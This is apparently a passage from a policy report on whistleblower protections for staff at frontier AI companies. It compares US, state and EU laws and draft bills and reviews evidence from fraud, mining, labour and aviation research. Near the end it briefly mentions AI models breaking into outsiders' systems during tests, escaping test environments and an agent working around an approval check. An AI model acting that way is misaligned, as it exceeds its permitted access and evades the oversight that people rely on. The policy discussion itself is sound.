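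The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the same month, offers whistleblowers less protection. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as raising leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard. But the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions protection only for employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. The draft would apparently not protect someone who reported a danger that broke no law, although New York and California both cover some dangers of that kind.

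For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. A company could argue that these include SB 53's special whistleblower rules, because those rules apply only to frontier developers. If that argument succeeded, a California tester could lose the right to report a danger that breaks no law. Both states' general whistleblower laws should survive, since the draft exempts laws that apply to everyone. But the draft would also create federal duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to audits, so there would be more violations to report.

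Its sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that the bill would require audits and transparency reports. It was referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. None of the federal whistleblower proposals was law in early December 2026.

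### One warning under each law

Suppose a tester at a large AI company finds that a model could help someone with little training grow a virus that might kill thousands of people. Managers have read the results, published everything the law requires and scheduled the release for next week. They have broken no rule. The tester reasonably believes the release would be a terrible mistake and sends the results to a regulator.

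The table shows whether each law or proposal would protect the tester from retaliation, and what would change if the tester were a contractor or told someone else. Each row assumes the tester works where that law applies.

| Law or proposal | Employee tells a regulator | Contractor tells a regulator | Employee tells an outside evaluator | Employee tells the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | No | No | No | No |
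| SB 53 | Yes, if the tester is a covered employee | No | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU directive | Only with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Same | Generally no | Sometimes, if they suspect a breach |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the report involves fraud or a violation of SEC rules | Possibly, on the same condition | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Same | No | No |
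| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | No | No | No |

New York law protects the tester most clearly. It requires employees to tell their employer first, and the tester has probably met that requirement because the managers already know about the danger. In California, a virus that could kill thousands should meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, and testers are the employees most likely to count as covered.

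California's treatment of contractors is hard to justify. LawAI notes that frontier companies frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). An employee and a contractor could run the same test, but only the employee could safely report the result. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but relying on that argument would be a large risk.

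None of the American laws or bills in the table protects a disclosure to an outside evaluator such as METR, unless the evaluator has some official role. One of the three OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs had been the company's contact with METR. Even a strong version of the federal bill might not have helped him if the dispute was only about what he told METR. It could have protected his reports to managers if they described a danger that the law covers.

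The evaluator's staff have a similar problem. They might discover that a company had published only its best results, but they work for a separate organization, often in an unpaid partnership with the company. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect anyone who receives access to a private AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections to employees of a listed company's contractors.

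A tester who goes to the press generally has no protection under the American laws in the table. The EU directive protects public disclosure under certain conditions, which OpenAI's policy repeats for its European staff. Under the federal bill, a tester could tell a member of Congress, who could raise the matter in a public hearing. This would be slower than calling a reporter, but the tester would keep the right to sue if dismissed.

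### Objections to broader protection

Companies can reasonably object that "substantial and specific danger" is vague, since neither executives nor employees can be sure which complaints it covers. But decades of decisions about federal workers give courts guidance on interpreting it, and California's experience suggests that more exact wording can increase the uncertainty. A threshold of 50 casualties looks clear but is hard to apply to a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

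A stronger objection to protecting employees who report is that they may reveal secrets, since a report about a dangerous model may contain the instructions that make it dangerous. SB 53 and the federal bill mainly address this by limiting who may receive a report. But LawAI finds that California doesn't require the attorney general to keep such reports confidential. A secure channel with trained staff would protect the company as well as the employee.

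Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a "lawful act" of reporting, but a company might argue that giving the government secret test results about such a danger was not lawful. The bill should state that confidential reports to the government count as lawful acts.

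Some employees will also report in bad faith. An engineer who expects to be dismissed in March could send a warning in February and then claim retaliation. The reasonable-belief requirement excludes invented dangers, but not a real concern raised at a convenient moment. SB 53 lets a company discipline people for unrelated conduct, even while a court order protects them. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers rewards, which removes one motive for weak claims.

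Gitau and colleagues propose that courts should presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. The company could rebut the presumption, but the engineer's tactic would still become more attractive. The presumption would also help honest employees, since a company controls most of the evidence about its motives. A fair compromise might be to apply it only when the company had no written record of a problem with the employee before the report.

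### What happens to the release

In the virus example, even the strongest law protects the tester's job without delaying the model's release. Under SB 53, a court can order the company to take the tester back. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

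In the reporting model, these laws make a report less risky but do little to raise p, the chance that the report changes the decision. None of these laws or bills requires a company to consult its testers before a release or lets testers delay one.

The FRONTIER Act could raise p by giving the government power to intervene. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A tester's results might then provide the evidence to stop a release, although the tester would have no vote on it and no right to attend the meeting where the company decided to go ahead.

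## What studies of other industries show

Legal protection makes a company safer only if protected employees report more and someone acts on their reports. AI companies publish no figures for testing either condition. In other industries, economists have used records of frauds, safety complaints and injuries to measure the effects of legal protection, rewards, hotlines, board seats and unions.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

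In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed it. Managers or directors revealed 64 of the cases. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

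Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while most outsiders have to search for it. AI testers have the same advantage, and fewer others could expose problems in their place. Industry regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, exposed 13 percent of the frauds, but no regulator routinely inspects AI companies.

The sample includes only frauds that were exposed. If employees knew about hundreds of other frauds and kept quiet, the 17 percent would make them look more willing to speak than they were. Credit for exposing a fraud is also hard to assign. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because the scandal was already coming out. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the press would get the credit.

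After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced new protections in 2002, employees' share of these cases fell from 18 to 13 percent. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the protections had not encouraged more employees to come forward. The figures give no sign that the law helped, but they are weak evidence that it failed, because auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, which would have lowered everyone else's. Suppose that employees exposed 18 of every 100 frauds before the act and auditors exposed 6. If auditors then exposed 30 and everyone else exposed as many as before, employees' share would fall to about 15 percent.

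### When retaliation costs less

Workers who can fall back on unemployment benefits have less to lose from being fired. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when these benefits rose sharply, employees complained to the regulator about workplace safety more often. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect appeared mainly at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

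*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a summary of the same research, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9 percent if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. That figure is extrapolated from the effect of better benefits, and nobody has observed such complete protection. It also can't show how many people would still keep quiet, because nobody can count unreported hazards. Still, the research supports the part of the reporting model that says more employees report real problems when they have less to lose.

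Workers also seem to speak more freely when they could easily find another job, though the evidence is indirect. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied harassment charges that American workers filed with a federal agency. When unemployment rose or unemployment benefits fell sharply, workers filed charges more selectively, which implies that more victims stayed silent.

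More complaints are useful only if they prevent harm. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied deaths and injuries in states that barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. They attribute 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of these protections.

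This is the best evidence here that protection from dismissal saves lives, but only part of it applies to AI. The rule also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, which made accidents more expensive for employers and gave them a reason to prevent them even if nobody blew the whistle. The victims of a dangerous AI model would mostly be people outside the company, who would have no claim to workers' compensation.

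### Rewards, and life after whistleblowing

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had made suing more rewarding in some regions but not in others, so the researchers could compare the two groups of regions.

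Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5 percent longer, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra lawsuits weren't frivolous. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have told their employer first.

Dyck and colleagues found a much larger difference between industries. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and a whistleblower can often claim a reward, but 14 percent elsewhere. The difference remained after they allowed for regulation and the number of layers of management. Health care may still differ in other ways, so the appeals-court comparison is more convincing.

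Dey and colleagues also ran background checks on up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with similar people who had worked for the same firms. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years.

The background checks may understate what whistleblowers lost. They recorded the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived, so someone who lost half their salary but kept their house might appear to have lost nothing. Only 21 percent of employee whistleblowers reported no retaliation, and more than a third said their employer had fired them. Dyck and colleagues report a similar figure, but for only 17 people: 82 percent of named whistleblowers alleged that they lost their jobs or saw their duties change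 significantly. All these people had gone public or to court, so the figures leave out anyone whose manager quietly fixed the problem.

Counting lawsuits also misses frauds that companies never attempt because they fear a whistleblower. According to Chicago Booth, research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College found that whistleblower programs that offer rewards can help deter fraud.

Very large rewards for whistleblowers could reduce reporting. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a mathematical model in which companies respond to high rewards by telling employees less. Past a certain point, whistleblowing becomes rarer because fewer people know enough to report. No data yet confirm this prediction, but it resembles Joshua Achiam's warning that product teams would shut safety researchers out of meetings.

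Similar rewards for whistleblowers at AI companies would also need a new source of money. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers out of what the government recovers, and a company that releases a dangerous model may not have taken any money from the government. Congress would have to fund the rewards from fines or a public fund.

### When regulators respond

Employees also keep quiet because they expect nothing to happen. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) tested what happens when a regulator publicizes its enforcement. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in the United States, issued press releases about violations with penalties above a cutoff, but not about those just below it. Using 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023, they compared tips from workers in the same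 industry between counties with penalties above the cutoff and counties with penalties just below it.

Tips rose by about 15 percent, or roughly 400 in all, after a press release. The increase came mainly after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program, and the extra tips concerned the same kinds of violation. Inspections rose by about 14 percent. OSHA offered workers no new legal protection or money, so the releases probably worked by telling people where to report and persuading them that somebody would act. In the reporting model, this raises p, employees' estimate of the chance that a report changes the decision.

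Fear still mattered, because the effect appeared mainly in states where more workers belong to unions. The effect also disappeared after about six months. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe practices. If they respond as workers covered by OSHA did, the state will need to keep repeating the request, and it would do even better to publicize cases in which a tip led to action.

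The study's estimate of prevented injuries is less reliable. Heese and Leonelli calculate that the press releases prevented 144 injuries, which requires a decline of 48 percent, but in one place they give the decline as 0.48 percent. At that rate, the total would be one or two.

Regulators may not treat all warnings alike. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025) summarizes a study that found racial disparities in how OSHA responded to complaints and estimated that the resulting injuries cost at least $27.5 million. Anonymity and unions can make it safer to complain, but neither reduced the disparities in how OSHA responded.

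### Hotlines inside companies

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms, comparing firms whose employees used their internal reporting systems heavily with those whose employees used them little. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, firms faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the systems, their reports were more detailed, and management followed up more often.

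Welch wrote in Security Magazine that companies with busier hotlines also tended to have higher profits, and that secondhand reports were more valuable than people had assumed. Secondhand reports matter at AI companies because an engineer may hear about a skipped test from a colleague who is too nervous to report it.

The comparison can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may have both trusting employees and few legal problems, and installing the same hotline at a badly run company might change nothing. The data came from NAVEX, which sells these systems, although Stubben and Welch did the analysis. Their results are still a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as good news.

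### Workers on boards

Germany requires many companies to give employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In 1994 it dropped this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones had to keep giving workers one-third of the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used national social security records to compare companies founded shortly before and after the change.

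Worker representation had no detectable effect on wages, and the results rule out an increase of more than about 4 percent. Companies with worker directors also didn't invest less. A summary of the study reports that their long-term capital stocks were 40 to 50 percent higher, though *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes only "slightly higher capital intensity". Either result contradicts a 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with such power would consume a firm's assets and drive away its investors.

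In 1991, Finland introduced a softer version, which gave employees at firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation on a board or an advisory council and left each firm to negotiate the details with its staff. In *Voice at Work*, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) compared firms just above that size with smaller ones before and after the change. They found that labor productivity rose and that firms dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed. Wages rose slightly, and other measures of job quality improved little, if at all.

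However, employees were no less likely to leave, which doesn't fit well with Hirschman's theory that people can speak up instead of leaving. AI companies shouldn't expect a staff council to keep worried researchers from resigning. The recession also weakens the study, because it may have affected larger and smaller firms differently.

Jäger and Schoefer report similarly small effects in France, where large firms had to add worker directors in 2015 and relations between unions and employers are much more hostile. They also examined ten major reforms across Europe and found no significant effect on wage growth or productivity, although the national figures are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

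They give several reasons for the small effects. Shareholders can nearly always outvote worker directors. Many European employees already have an informal say, and other institutions, such as industry-wide wage bargaining, may already deal with the problems that board seats would address. Most American AI companies have no such bargaining, so a board seat could have a larger effect there, for better or worse.

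None of these studies measured whether worker directors prevented dangerous decisions. They weaken the argument that a few employee directors would frighten off investors or stop a company from building anything. The Finnish results suggest that companies can benefit from information that staff share with managers, even if staff have no veto. But they also show that representation often changes little, so a safety advocate who wins one seat on a board of nine may not make the next release any safer.

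### Unions and coal mines

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) provides more direct evidence about danger by comparing union and nonunion underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. These ranges reflect statistical uncertainty, so the difference in deaths could be moderate or very large.

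However, union mines reported *more* injuries overall. Morantz attributes this to differences in how miners and managers report injuries at union and nonunion mines. A strained back can easily go unrecorded at a nonunion mine, but a death is much harder to hide. A researcher who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

Earlier studies of mines in the 1970s found no benefit, or even more injuries, at union mines. Most studies of unions and accidents in other industries haven't found a significant benefit either. Morantz had better data than her predecessors and allowed for factors such as a mine's size and geology, but miners don't join unions at random, and safer mines may differ in ways she couldn't observe. She also can't share the government data on which mines had unions, so other researchers can't easily check her results.

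The miners' union had unusual powers. Its local safety committees inspected mines themselves, accompanied government inspectors and, under a contract with the employers, could shut down a hazardous section of a mine in extreme cases. An AI union would have none of these powers if it bargained only over pay, hours and holidays, the subjects that the law would require Google DeepMind to negotiate. The nearest equivalent would be a committee of testers who could examine a model for themselves and delay its release.

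### Learning from mistakes without punishing them

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly and hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a system for reporting such mistakes the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

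1. A pilot who makes a mistake or notices a hazard sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions.
3. They return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, which serves as a dated receipt, and remove identifying details from the report.
4. They warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards and put many reports in a public database.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, unless they involve accidents or crimes, which the system excludes. The agency can still investigate a mistake it hears about in another way and put a violation on the pilot's record. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if they reported the mistake within ten days, it was unintentional, and they have no other violation in the past five years. NASA can therefore learn what went wrong while the FAA separately decides whether anyone is to blame.

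Airlines also run their own reporting programs, in which representatives of the airline, the FAA and usually the union try to agree on how to respond to each report. Employees therefore usually help judge reports as well as submit them.

A similar system could help with failures like the one on June 27, 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a cybersecurity evaluation continue after an alert. One of them might have reported doubts the next morning without having to accuse a colleague or admit to misconduct. A neutral agency that collected reports from every frontier company could also warn the rest when one reported a problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both got into outsiders' systems during tests that year, so the companies had similar problems to learn from.

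Removing names from reports would protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier AI companies. The agency might have to keep many reports secret and publish only general warnings. A system for honest mistakes would also be unsuitable for cases where an executive deliberately skips a safety review, because those cases call for an investigation and perhaps a penalty.

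Nobody can say how many lives the aviation system has saved. People choose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't show how often a mistake happens, and there is no comparable American airline industry without the system. Flying also became safer for other reasons. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

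### What carries over to AI companies

In other industries, researchers can compare thousands of workplaces and count the injuries afterwards. There are too few frontier AI companies to compare this way, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it. Suppose each of five companies has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 60 percent (0.99^50). If better protection for staff halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 78 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the protection had worked.

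Smaller failures are common enough to count and compare from year to year. If the same five companies had 40 escapes from test environments one year and 20 the next, the drop would probably not be due to chance. But as the coal mines showed, employees report more when they trust the reporting system, so the most useful events to count are those that somebody would notice even if no employee reported them.

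| Event | Who might notice without a staff report | What a rise would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into an outsider's system | The outsider, as Hugging Face did | More failures |
| A release goes ahead before a required review | A safety committee that checks every release | More bypassed reviews |
| An agent works around an approval check in a test | Perhaps nobody | More failures or better reporting |
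| An employee has a safety concern | Nobody | More problems or more trust |

A few hundred dollars a week in unemployment benefits might decide whether a warehouse worker complains, but would hardly matter to an AI researcher who earns $400,000 a year and could probably live for years on savings. The risk of losing equity is a greater obstacle to speaking up. The expected reward of $140,000 in the False Claims Act study is about 7 percent of the nearly $2 million in vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. AI staff, like other workers, would probably speak up more if they had less to lose, but securing their shares would do far more than replacing a few months' wages.

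AI researchers can also find another job more easily than most workers, which should make them less afraid to speak out. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI publicly and soon joined Anthropic. But only a few companies build frontier models, and researchers may fear being blacklisted by those few even though thousands of other companies would hire them. Being able to change jobs easily also makes it easier to leave without saying anything.

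Outsiders can usually check whether a company has broken rules on fraud or workplace safety. An inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, and an auditor can compare an invoice with a delivery. AI testers often have to report a judgment, such as that a model would be dangerous if used by someone with more time and better tools than they had. Two competent testers may disagree, and a regulator without access to the model can't tell who is right. The extra tips OSHA received led to inspections because it had inspectors to send. A tip about a frontier model will achieve much less until somebody outside the company has the expertise and legal power to examine the model.
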